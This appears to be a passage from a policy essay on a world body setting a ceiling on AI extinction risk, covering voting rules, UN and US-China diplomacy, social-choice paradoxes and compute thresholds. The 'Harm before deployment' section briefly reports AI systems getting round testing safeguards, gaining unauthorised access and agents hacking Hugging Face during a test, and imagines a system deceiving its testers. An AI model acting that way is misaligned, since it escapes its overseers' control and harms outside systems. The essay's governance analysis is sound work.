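Voters could follow a world legislature more easily if its mandate were limited to extinction risk. A voter in Kenya would need to know the current ceiling, whether her representative voted to raise it, and the main arguments, all of which a newspaper could report in a paragraph. She would not have to follow work on fishing, trade and refugees. The coalition behind the International Criminal Court also suggests that campaigners can organise worldwide around a single subject, even if they couldn't support a full system of parties.

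The narrow mandate helps much less with estimating whether a particular project is below the ceiling. Voters can see the ceiling, but only a few specialists can make these estimates, and many of them work for the companies concerned. AI companies would have strong reasons to lobby the panel that makes the estimates. Christiano's worry therefore applies more strongly to this panel than to the assembly. The cheapest remedy is probably to pay for independent specialists in countries that have no frontier developers and to give them access to the evidence.

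### Five ways to set the number

How the world body votes matters about as much as who votes in it. If the treaty lets developers do anything the body has not forbidden, they face no limit when the body fails to reach a decision. If they need the body's permission to start a project, the same failure prevents any risk from new projects. A veto would therefore protect the host state's company under the first treaty but stop it from starting a project under the second.

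| Decision rule | Who can block | If inaction means no limit | If inaction means no new projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of states | Any one state | The host state can keep its company free | Any state can stop every company |
| Majority of persons | Half of the voters | Half of humanity can prevent a ceiling | Half of humanity can keep the ban |
| Majority of states | Half of the states | 97 governments can prevent a ceiling | 97 governments can keep the ban |
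| Majority of both persons and states | Half of either | Either half can prevent a ceiling | Either half can keep the ban |
| Randomly selected assembly | Half of its members | About 500 people in 1,000 can prevent a ceiling | About 500 people can keep the ban |

Unanimity would be the strongest protection for small countries if new projects were banned until every country agreed to allow them. Kenya could then refuse to let anyone take the risk, and so could a government that wanted to be paid for its consent. If projects are instead allowed until every country agrees to a limit, Kenya's veto is useless to it, because it can only block a limit that would have protected its people.

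Deciding by a majority of the world's people would match the equal vote that the proposal promises. Americans are about 4% of the world and could not block anything alone. Indians and Chinese together are a little over a third, so they would need allies as well. The body could avoid deadlock by asking each voter to write down a preferred ceiling and adopting the middle one. But many countries don't hold free elections. If Beijing could decide how 1.4 billion votes were cast, one government would control more than a sixth of the world's votes on the ceiling, and they would be counted as the choices of individual citizens.

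Voting by state would be simpler to organise because governments already have delegations at the United Nations, where a majority is 97 of 193 members. But the 97 smallest members together have less than 5% of the world's population, and they could set the ceiling for everyone else, while India and China would have only one vote each.

Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to change its constitution. A similar rule in a world body would keep large populations and small states from overruling each other, but it would also cause more deadlock. Suppose the ceiling on risk is one in 10,000. The middle voter wants to raise it to one in 1,000, and the middle state wants to lower it to one in a million. Neither change can pass, so the ceiling stays the same. The rule would be sensible if the starting ceiling had been chosen carefully, but dangerous if there were no ceiling yet,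 because deadlock could prevent the body from adopting one.

An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include about 180 Indians, 42 Americans, seven Kenyans and one or two Bolivians. They could spend weeks questioning experts, which no electorate of billions can do. No state would have a veto inside the assembly, though a government could refuse to let its citizens attend or intimidate those who did. List and Koenig-Archibugi cite experiments with local and national samples in which discussion brought people's preferences closer to fitting along a single dimension. Nobody knows whether discussion would work as well across languages and political systems.

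Chance would also matter in close decisions. If 52% of humanity wanted the stricter of two ceilings, a random assembly of 1,000 would still vote the other way about one time in ten. With 60% in favour, that would almost never happen. Members would never stand for election, so voters could not punish them for their decisions, and a company would need to reach only 500 people to bribe half the assembly. A larger assembly, secret ballots and a second assembly to confirm any increase in the ceiling would reduce these problems.

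Of the five options, the middle choice of all voters comes closest to the proposal's principle, and the randomly selected assembly could start soonest. Both depend on host states agreeing beforehand to obey the result.

### What one veto did in Geneva

The week before the UN's AI summit in Barbados, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human deciding to. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

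*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. On 21 November, the conference agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and Brazil's ambassador complained to reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

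A majority vote would probably have produced a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under consensus, the states that most wanted to avoid restrictions could do so without persuading anybody, simply by withholding agreement, because no rule against the weapons was in force. If the convention had banned the weapons until everyone agreed to allow them, a veto by Austria or Mexico would have kept them banned.

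But military powers would probably not have joined a convention with that default. Governments accept consensus partly because it lets them join without giving anything up. The states that negotiated the International Criminal Court's treaty instead adopted a strong text by vote, and some of the most powerful states stayed out. Governments negotiating a ceiling on extinction risk would also have to choose between a strong text and the membership of powerful states.

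### Who speaks for the world now

The United Nations has set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, sought through an open call to all regions and disciplines, who write an annual report on risks, opportunities and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting that is meant to bring together governments, industry, civil society and scientists to exchange practices and look for common ground. El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), called the Dialogue the first United Nations platform for discussing AI governance.

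The Dialogue has brought many more governments into discussions about AI. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never taken part in such discussions before. But the participants represent governments and organisations, and they don't vote on rules. The experts on the panel serve because of what they know. The nurse in Nairobi can neither choose nor remove them, and the panel has no power to stop a project.

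On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, closed the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety by calling on governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk. Guterres wanted them to develop it "within the next year" with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. It would cover safety tests, standards, transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, none of which is a limit on how much risk developers may run.

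HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported before the summit that organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation. He expected it to help countries build their own safety institutions. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). This fits the proposal's view of local deployment better than its view of the ceiling.

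Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Other governments have signed stronger statements. Thirty-two states and the European Commission support a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, and 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security by the time of the summit, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. French President Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market, which would give countries that buy AI some power over those that build it.

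Mottley made a similar point about small states, which often cannot influence the rules that affect them. She told the summit that governments should have the right to switch off any system they buy, as a condition of the purchase. That right would give Barbados control over an AI system in one of its banks, but it wouldn't protect Barbadians from a training project in California.

The United States and China could do much more about that project than the summit could. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 11 November, *US,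 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two governments were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Specialists expect little beyond a channel for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. A warning channel helps after something has gone wrong, which is late for a risk of extinction. It also involves only two governments, whose countries have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and China's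 government does not face competitive elections.

The governments that could enforce a ceiling are talking to each other, while most of the governments whose people would be exposed to the risk are talking at the United Nations. Neither process involves asking individuals how much risk to accept.

### Asking people directly

Surveys would be a better guide than governments' speeches to whether people would accept a world decision. List and Koenig-Archibugi cite a 2007 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and WorldPublicOpinion.org, which asked people in twelve countries whether the UN Security Council should have the right to authorise military force to prevent severe human rights violations such as genocide. A majority agreed in every country.

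The answer is encouraging because using force to stop genocide would override a state's control of its own territory. But almost nobody defends genocide, and five governments can veto Security Council decisions, so respondents could agree without accepting that a majority of foreigners might outvote them. List and Koenig-Archibugi also point out that even national polls rarely ask people to rank all the options, which is necessary to reveal a circle of majorities.

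Someone who tells a survey that AI needs "international rules" might want a treaty between governments, a UN agency, or a world vote that binds her own country. A better survey could ask people in the United States, China, India and Kenya whether their country should obey a ceiling that most of the world had voted for, first if the ceiling were looser than they thought safe, and then if it were so strict that their own companies had to stop. American and Chinese answers to the second question would be especially useful, because a world vote on the ceiling depends on those two countries accepting the result when they lose.

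## When views on one part depend on another

By Bostrom's calculation, how much extinction risk the nurse in Nairobi should accept depends on whether the new medicines will reach Kenya. Under the proposal, she would vote on the risk ceiling, but sharing across borders would depend on agreements between governments, and nobody can make the host state agree. She would therefore have to vote before knowing whether Kenya will get the medicines.

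### Separable preferences

The case for separate electorates assumed separable preferences, which let a voter decide one question without knowing the answers to the others. Write *x* and *x′* for two possible answers to one question, *y* and *y′* for two possible answers to another, and ≻ for "is better, in her view, than". Her preference on the *x* question is independent of the *y* question if

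(*x*, *y*) ≻ (*x′*, *y*) exactly when (*x*, *y′*) ≻ (*x′*, *y′*)

for every choice of answers. Her preferences are separable if this holds for each question in turn. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, point out that independence can run in one direction only. The nurse wants the medicines at every ceiling, so her view on sharing is independent of the ceiling, but her view on the ceiling depends on sharing.

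Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, call such preferences "independent" and give an example of a voter who lacks them. Her ballot has one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build more prisons, and she thinks the prisons are already overcrowded. She would most like both to pass, then both to fail, then new prisons alone, and lastly longer sentences alone. She would therefore vote for new prisons if she knew the longer sentences would pass, but against new prisons if she knew the longer sentences would fail. Because she votes on both at once, she doesn't know which will happen and may regret her vote the next day.

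Separability is a demanding condition. Two yes-or-no questions have four combined results, which a voter can rank in 24 ways, and only 8 of those rankings are separable. With three questions there are 40,320 rankings, of which 384 are separable, less than 1%. These counts don't estimate how many real voters have separable preferences, because people don't choose their rankings at random. A Peruvian's view on the risk ceiling surely doesn't depend on Kenya's rules on X-ray software. Views on the ceiling and on the sharing of gains are much more closely related.

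### Voting question by question

Suppose three voters decide on bond issues for schools, roads and water. Each wants two of the three, but thinks borrowing for all three would wreck the state's credit, and ranks that result last.

| | Schools | Roads | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

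The state borrows for all three, and everyone gets the result they like least. Lacy and Niou's *A Problem with Referendums* (2000) showed that when some voters' preferences aren't separable, majority voting can miss a combination that would beat every other in a straight vote, choose one that would lose to every other, or, as with the bonds, choose one that every voter thinks worse than every alternative. It also found one of these failures in a real vote on the internet.

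A related paradox can be shown from vote counts alone, without assumptions about preferences. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed that when people vote on three questions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In the bond example, nobody voted for all three. They also found that when Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions in 1990, not one of about 1.8 million voters chose the combination that won in the county. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 questions allow about 268 million combinations.

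The votes on three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are a clearer example. Two passed and one failed in the county, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. The ballots could not record second choices, though some of the other voters may have found the result an acceptable one. With only two questions, the winning combination can never be the least popular of the four possible ones, but it can be the third most popular. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

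Separable preferences rule out a result that everyone ranks last, but they don't guarantee a good one. Suppose each of the three voters votes the same way on each bond issue whatever happens to the others, and cares far more about stopping the one bond they oppose (the water bond, for voter 1) than about the other two. All three bonds still pass, though every voter would have preferred that none did.

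Lacy and Niou compare three remedies: voting on whole combinations, voting on the questions in sequence, and trading votes. They found that sequential voting and vote trading both prevent the two worst outcomes, a combination that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other and one that everyone thinks is worse than every alternative. They think legislatures are better than referendums at voting in sequence and trading votes. A referendum therefore lets more people take part in a decision but lowers the quality of their participation.

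These results concern one electorate voting on several questions, whereas the proposal has different electorates vote on different questions. The uncertainty is the same, since the nurse cannot know what the host state will do, but the remedies are harder to apply because members of one electorate have no votes to trade in the other.

### Why legislatures divide questions anyway

Legislatures have a good reason to divide questions among committees. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when people vote on several issues at once, there is almost never a proposal that beats all the others, and whoever controls the order of votes can then lead the majority to any result. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, starts from this problem and examines what happens when a legislature considers one issue at a time.

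In Shepsle's model, each committee has its own subject, and a rule limits how other members may amend its proposals. If a safety committee can change only the ceiling and a finance committee can change only the tax rate, nobody can win over a few members at a time by proposing a new combination of the two. Voting can then settle on a result that no permitted change would defeat, which he calls a structure-induced equilibrium.

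The proposal has the advantage of making stable decisions more likely. A world assembly with power over everything could keep replacing one decision with another, or its chair could steer the outcome, whereas an assembly that only sets the ceiling will usually settle near the middle voter's choice. But a stable result can still be poor. If everyone would be better off with a looser ceiling and more sharing, but no single body may change both, the result could be stable because nobody is allowed to propose the improvement.

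Shepsle's committees also belong to a legislature, which limits their independence. If the legislature finds that its committees keep producing bad combinations, it can change which subjects each one handles, whereas the world constituency and the host state have no parent body that could do this.

### A training run that both sides want

In this illustrative example, a company in the host state wants to do a training run. The world constituency votes first, setting a risk ceiling just above or just below the run's risk, which in effect allows or blocks the run. If the run goes ahead, the host state's voters decide whether to share the gains with other countries. The world's payoffs are those of a typical voter outside the host state.

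| Outcome | World | Host state |
|---|---|---|
| Run and share | 6 | 7 |
| Run without sharing | −4 | 10 |
| No run | 0 | 0 |

People outside the host state lose 4 if the run goes ahead without sharing, because they bear the risk and receive nothing. Sharing reduces the host state's payoff by 3.

Once the run is over, the host's voters get 7 if they share the gains and 10 if they keep them, so they keep them. The world's voters know this in advance. They are choosing between −4 from a run without sharing and 0 from no run, so they refuse the run. Both sides end up with 0, although both would prefer a run with sharing, which gives the world 6 and the host 7. Nobody made a mistake or lacked information. The host state could promise to share, but the world has no reason to believe it, because the host would gain 3 by breaking the promise.

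The trouble comes from the world's view of the run, which depends on sharing. Here are the same payoffs beside two variations in which it doesn't, with the world's payoff first in each pair:

| | Original | World gains either way | World loses either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and share | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | −1, 7 |
| Run without sharing | −4, 10 | 2, 10 | −4, 10 |
| No run | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Result | No run | Run without sharing | No run |
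| Would another outcome suit both better? | Yes, run and share | No | No |

Separate votes work when the host state's choice doesn't change whether the world gains or loses from the run. If the world gains either way, its voters approve the run without having to guess what the host will do. They don't get the share they would like, which may be unfair, but no other outcome would be better for both sides. If the world loses either way, its voters refuse, and the host can't offer them anything within the example that would change their minds.

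A survey could show which column is closest to people's real views by asking respondents for their preferred ceiling twice, once assuming that other countries will share in the gains and once assuming that they won't. If most people would recoil from the gamble, as Häggström expects, they lose either way, and a promise of medicines wouldn't change their vote on the ceiling. People who reason as Bostrom does belong in the original column.

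### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen described a similar conflict in 1970, in an argument about personal liberty. Dietrich and List (2007) retell his example in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. Two people, Lewd and Prude, share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

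A liberal society lets people decide what they read. Lewd therefore decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he chooses to read it. Prude decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he chooses nobody. Yet both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd. These three verdicts form a circle, and so do the verdicts on the training run:

| | The book | The training run |
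|---|---|---|
| One side's right | Lewd: "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads" | World: "no run" beats "run without sharing" |
| The other side's right | Prude: "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads" | Host: "run without sharing" beats "run and share" |
| What both prefer | "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads" | "Run and share" beats "no run" |

Whichever outcome society picks, one of the three verdicts ranks another outcome above it. Sen proved that whenever at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, and society follows every unanimous preference, some set of individual preferences will produce a circle like this.

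One reply to Sen is that society should uphold the rights and overrule the unanimous preference. Dietrich and List explain that a society might do this because the preference rests on unacceptable motives, such as a wish to meddle in other people's private lives. This is a fair answer to Lewd and Prude, who agree only because each wants to control the other's reading. It is much weaker for the training run, because the nurse who wants a share of the gains in return for a risk to her life isn't meddling in American affairs. There is therefore less reason to uphold both sides' rights at the expense of an outcome they both want.

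### Dietrich and List's theorem

Sen's result is about preferences. Dietrich and List extend it to judgments, meaning decisions to accept or reject a proposition. Logic connects many propositions, so a group's verdicts can contradict one another even if every member's own verdicts are consistent. They use these definitions:

- A subgroup is *decisive* on a proposition if the whole group has to accept it whenever all the subgroup's members accept it, and reject it whenever they all reject it.
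- The *unanimity principle* says that the whole group accepts any proposition that every member accepts.
- The propositions are *connected* if any two of them can clash. This means that some answer to each, together with some set of other propositions under discussion, makes a contradiction, although that set is compatible with either answer alone.

According to the theorem, if the propositions are connected, no decision rule can always give consistent results while following the unanimity principle and making two subgroups with no members in common each decisive on a proposition. Such a rule exists if the propositions are not connected.

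The proof uses two answers, *p* and *q*, that contradict each other given a set of other propositions. Suppose everyone in one subgroup accepts *p* and the set, and everyone else accepts *q* and the set. Each person's view is consistent. But the group must accept *p* because of one subgroup's right, *q* because of the other's, and the set because of the unanimity principle, so its view is inconsistent.

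Now suppose the people outside the host state decide whether "the risk is under the ceiling", and the host state's citizens decide whether "if it is, go ahead". The third proposition is "go ahead". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which leaves four consistent views:

| The risk is under the ceiling | If it is, go ahead | Go ahead | Who holds this view |
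|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Nobody |
| True | False | False | Everyone outside the host state |
| False | True | True | Nobody |
| False | True | False | Everyone in the host state |
| **True** | **True** | **False** | **The whole group, which is inconsistent** |

People outside the host state think the project's risk is under the ceiling but oppose the project, perhaps because they will get none of the gains. People in the host state would approve the project if its risk were under the ceiling, but they think it isn't. Both groups therefore oppose going ahead. Yet the outside group has the final say on whether the risk is under the ceiling, and the host state has the final say on whether to approve the project if it is, so their two decisions together imply that the project should go ahead.

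This could happen if the host state passed a law automatically licensing any project the world body had cleared, which would be a natural way to spare its companies a second review. The obvious remedy is to let the host state vote on each project itself, and the proposal allows the state to be stricter than the world body.

But the conflict then takes another form. Suppose everyone accepts the rule that a project should go ahead if its risk is under the ceiling. People outside the host state judge that the risk is under it, but the host state's citizens judge that it isn't and block the project. The group has accepted both the rule and the finding on the risk, yet refused to go ahead. As long as the propositions are connected, the designers of the system can't avoid every conflict, but they can choose which kind they get. Blocking a project that meets everyone's rule might deprive the world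 of a cure, but approving one that nobody wants might be catastrophic, so the host state should keep its vote on individual projects.

### Ten people, three of them in the host state

Dietrich and List's theorem requires two groups with no members in common, but a nation is part of the world. If the world constituency includes the host state's citizens, and a group is decisive only when all its members agree, the contradiction does not arise. Suppose everyone alive accepts that the risk is under the ceiling, and every citizen of the host state accepts that a project under the ceiling should go ahead. If those citizens are consistent, they also accept that the project should go ahead, so the world can't unanimously reject it.

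Large electorates rarely decide unanimously, however. Dietrich and List mention a stronger kind of decisiveness, in which a subgroup settles its question by majority vote, and here the conflict returns. For example, in a world of ten people, three of whom live in the host state, all ten vote on whether the risk is under the ceiling, and the three vote on the rule.

| | The risk is under the ceiling | If it is, go ahead | Go ahead |
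|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people outside the host state | Yes | No | No |
| 3 people in the host state | No | Yes | No |
| Who decides | All ten | The three | |
| Result | Accepted 7–3 | Accepted 3–0 | All ten reject it |

Although the groups overlap, the rules still lead to approval of a project that all ten people reject. The same conflict can arise without such a clean split. A consistent person who rejects "go ahead" can accept either of the other two propositions but not both. A majority of ten is six and a majority of three is two, so eight people are enough to pass both propositions without anyone contradicting themselves.

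This is a drawback of separate electorates. If all ten people had voted on both questions, the rule would have failed 7–3 and the results would have been consistent. Any two majorities of the same ten people must share at least two members, and those people would want to go ahead. A single electorate therefore can't pass both propositions while everyone rejects the conclusion. When the electorates differ, their majorities may have no members in common.

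Leaving the whole decision to a single electorate is safe only up to a point. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
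|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three reasons, yet all three workers reject the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they prove that any procedure sufficiently similar to majority voting is open to such contradictions. A world government that decided everything would have the same problem once a decision about frontier AI depended on three separate findings, but with unbundling the problem can arise with only two findings.

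### Do the escapes work?

Dietrich and List prove that the conflict disappears if the two groups' rights are unconnected, meaning that no answer to one group's question can contradict an answer to the other's, even in combination with other propositions under discussion. Kenya's rules on X-ray software and Japan's rules on hiring software are unconnected in this way. Each country's rules are probably also unconnected to the risk ceiling, unless a local use can affect the danger. But the ceiling and the sharing of gains are connected, because both affect whether people want the project at all.

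The designers could formally remove the connection by never holding a vote on "go ahead". The official decisions would then never contradict each other, but still nobody would want the project. Dietrich and List consider unconnected rights a severe requirement, and expect almost every realistic group decision to involve connections.

Deference is another of their ways to avoid the contradiction. Someone defers if she adopts other people's judgments on the questions that are theirs to decide. One such person is enough to prevent the contradiction, because her own view is consistent and already agrees with every right-holder's decision, so the whole group can adopt it. But this achieves little. If a woman who accepts all three propositions replaces one of the seven outsiders in the ten-person world, the unanimity principle no longer applies and the group can consistently go ahead, though nine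 of the ten people are against it.

Widespread deference would help more, at least on the risk. Dietrich and List distinguish rights people have because they know more from rights people have because a decision affects them. Whether a project's risk is under the ceiling is a factual question, best judged by whoever is most likely to be correct, which supports leaving the estimate to a panel of specialists appointed by both sides. If the host state's citizens trusted the panel, they would accept its finding even when they had guessed otherwise. But people outside the host state have no similar reason to defer on sharing, because the host state knows no more than they do about what they deserve.

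The paper's other condition on attitudes is tolerance, which means having no opinion that could clash with another group's decision on its own question. An outsider who thinks the risk is under the ceiling would have to be neutral on whether the project should go ahead, since opposing it would clash with a decision by the host state to proceed. This is a demanding condition for outsiders, because the project could kill them.

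### Deciding in the right order

Changing the order of the votes solves the problem in the payoff example. Suppose the host state votes first on whether to share the gains from any run, and the world then votes on the run. If the host votes to share, the world's voters get 6 from a run and 0 without one, so they approve it. If the host votes not to share, they get −4 from a run, so they refuse it. The host therefore gets 7 if it votes to share and 0 if it doesn't, so it votes to share, and both sides do better than with no run.

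Xia and colleagues give the general condition. Voting in sequence works well if the questions can be ordered so that every voter's view on each one depends only on those already decided. The world's view of the run depends on sharing, so the vote on sharing has to come before the vote on the run, which reverses the original order.

Sometimes no such order exists. The voter in the prison example wants new prisons only if sentences get longer, and longer sentences only if there are new prisons. Similarly, the host state might agree to share generously only under a loose ceiling, because that would bring in more profit, while the nurse would accept a loose ceiling only if the sharing were generous.

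Voting in sequence still helps a little in such cases, as Lacy and Niou found, but not reliably. Xia and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no questions in which sequential voting leads to a result that every voter ranks below four of the other seven possible results. *Strategic Sequential Voting* shows that even when voters are perfectly rational and know one another's preferences, the winner can be near the bottom of everyone's ranking. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* also shows that changing the order of the questions can't completely prevent this.

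Voting first would also let the host state choose how much to share. If the payoffs changed in proportion to the share, the world would gain from the run once the host shared more than 40% of what "run and share" involves. The host could offer 41% and get about 8.8, while the world would get barely more than zero. Both would do better than with no run, but the host would get nearly all the benefit.

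### Making the decision stick

An early vote to share is useful only if the host state can't reverse it. Once the run has succeeded, the host state's voters again compare 7 with 10, and a new government could repeal the promise. The world's voters would expect this and refuse the run, as before.

A commitment solves the problem if the host state would lose more by breaking it than the 3 it would gain. Suppose the host state deposits something worth 4 with the world body and loses it if it refuses to share. Keeping the gains is then worth 6 to the host state and sharing is worth 7, so it shares. The world's voters can rely on this and approve the run, even if they vote first. Between states, such a commitment would normally be a treaty, and how well a treaty works depends on its enforcement. The deposit is safer than a fine because the world body already has it when the run begins.

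Both electorates could instead vote on complete packages, and a run would go ahead only if they approved the same one. The world would reject "run without sharing", and both would approve "run and share". Brams and colleagues recommend letting voters choose among combinations when there are only two or three related questions, which give four or eight combinations. With many more questions, the list becomes too long for anyone to rank. Voting on packages gives the host state a say in the risk, which the proposal meant to leave to the world. But the host state's veto can't expose anyone to danger, because it can only stop a run.

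Dietrich and List also consider letting rights lapse when they conflict with a unanimous judgment. A workable version for frontier AI would stop any project opposed by two-thirds of the world's voters and two-thirds of the host state's voters, whatever they had decided on the ceiling and the rule. In the ten-person world, this would block the project that all ten reject. It would not enable the run that both sides want, which needs a promise to share that the host state can't take back.

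## Where the technology joins the parts

A binding promise to share the gains can reconcile the world's voters with the host state's, because they are divided by what they want. Facts about the technology can also link the parts of a decision, and a promise cannot change those facts. If the way Kenya's hospitals used AI raised the chance of human extinction, the world constituency could not keep that chance under its ceiling without some say over those hospitals.

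Six facts might make it hard to separate the world's decisions about frontier AI from national ones. Systems can do harm before anyone deploys them, and published models cross every border. The same chips train and run models, and AI speeds up AI research. Many ordinary uses might add up to a catastrophe. States also compete for power.

### Harm before deployment

Frontier AI can harm people in other countries while it is still being trained or tested, so deployment is not a natural dividing line between world and national decisions. Regulators of most products can wait until the product goes on sale, because a failure in testing, such as a car's brakes failing on a test track, hurts nobody in another country. If the same were true of frontier AI, developers could train and test whatever they liked, and each government could decide what to admit.

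Frontier systems can do harm while developers are still testing them. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test run.

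Testing overlaps with use because a realistic test gives the system tools, a task and sometimes a network connection, which are also what it needs to do damage. Developers also use new systems internally before selling them, so a check just before sale comes late. It also comes late because, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and a thief might steal it before then. When he wrote, no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none was likely to stop organised cybercriminals or a disloyal employee.

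This link is strong, but drawing the line between world and national decisions earlier in a system's development weakens it. Belfield sketches a series of checks in which a company notifies its government before a large training run, later has to submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval to begin. Outsiders would test the system during training, and regulators would decide whether it could be released.

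The world body would need similar powers. Suppose the ceiling is one in 10,000 and the panel estimates a project's risk at one in 100,000, so training begins. Halfway through, tests show that the system can deceive its testers, and the panel raises its estimate to one in 1,000. If the body could only approve or refuse projects at the start, it could not enforce its ceiling.

The definition of local deployment also has a gap. A company in California that uses its own unreleased system for office work is using an existing system within one country, so the host country alone would control that use. Closing the gap would require extending the world body's authority to everything a developer does with a frontier system before release. That is intrusive but manageable, because only a handful of companies build such systems.

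### Published models

A developer that sells access to a model through its own computers can cut off a customer, a country or everyone, but it can't take back the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, once it has published them. Companies have done both. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts the open-weight models of Meta and DeepSeek with closed systems such as GPT-4.

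Publishing a model in one country makes it available in every other, which links national decisions more tightly than anything else does. Kenya's power to refuse a published model therefore means little. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), drafted for Britain's 2023 AI summit, proposes a "kill switch" that would let regulators make companies halt a training run or withdraw access to a model. This wouldn't help much with a published model, because copies on privately owned computers would keep running.

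The need for hardware weakens the link a little. Large-scale use of a frontier model takes advanced chips, as Belfield notes, so someone with only a laptop can't do much with a copy of one of the biggest models. But this protection probably fades quickly, since Ball estimates that a capability costs a tenth as much after a year.

Publication can't be undone, which supports the division that subsidiarity suggested, with states controlling sales and the world controlling the publication of dangerous models. But limits on publication would disadvantage poorer countries. When the American government had Anthropic cut off foreigners in June 2026, a Nairobi hospital running a published model on its own machines would have been unaffected. Kenya therefore has a reason to want limits on publication to be no stricter than safety requires.

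### Chips and compute thresholds

Nobody can tell from a system's plans how dangerous it will be, so regulators have looked for something they can measure beforehand. They have usually chosen training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which extra rules apply.

Belfield gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. He describes 10²⁶ as a common trigger for extra scrutiny in 2024. A company knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and a compute threshold spares small developers. The threshold is also fairly easy to enforce, because the largest runs need huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers.

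The chips that train models also serve their users, so a threshold would not cleanly separate what the world is responsible for above it from what states are responsible for below it. Suppose several African governments built a data centre to run AI for their schools and hospitals, and it had 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. It could serve pupils and patients for eleven months of the year and train a frontier model in the twelfth, since it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The building would look the same throughout, so the world body could not enforce a limit on training without inspecting computers that countries use for local deployment.

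Belfield describes ways to inspect chips while learning little about the work they do. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how operators use their chips. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and one that answered late might be working on an undeclared training run. The challenges would show only whether a chip was busy. A chip reading X-rays might also answer late, so auditors would probably still need the usage reports.

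Inference, the computation a model does when it is used, is a harder problem. Some models give better answers when they do more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might therefore become as capable as one above it. Part of a system's capability would then depend on the customer's computers rather than the developer's training run.

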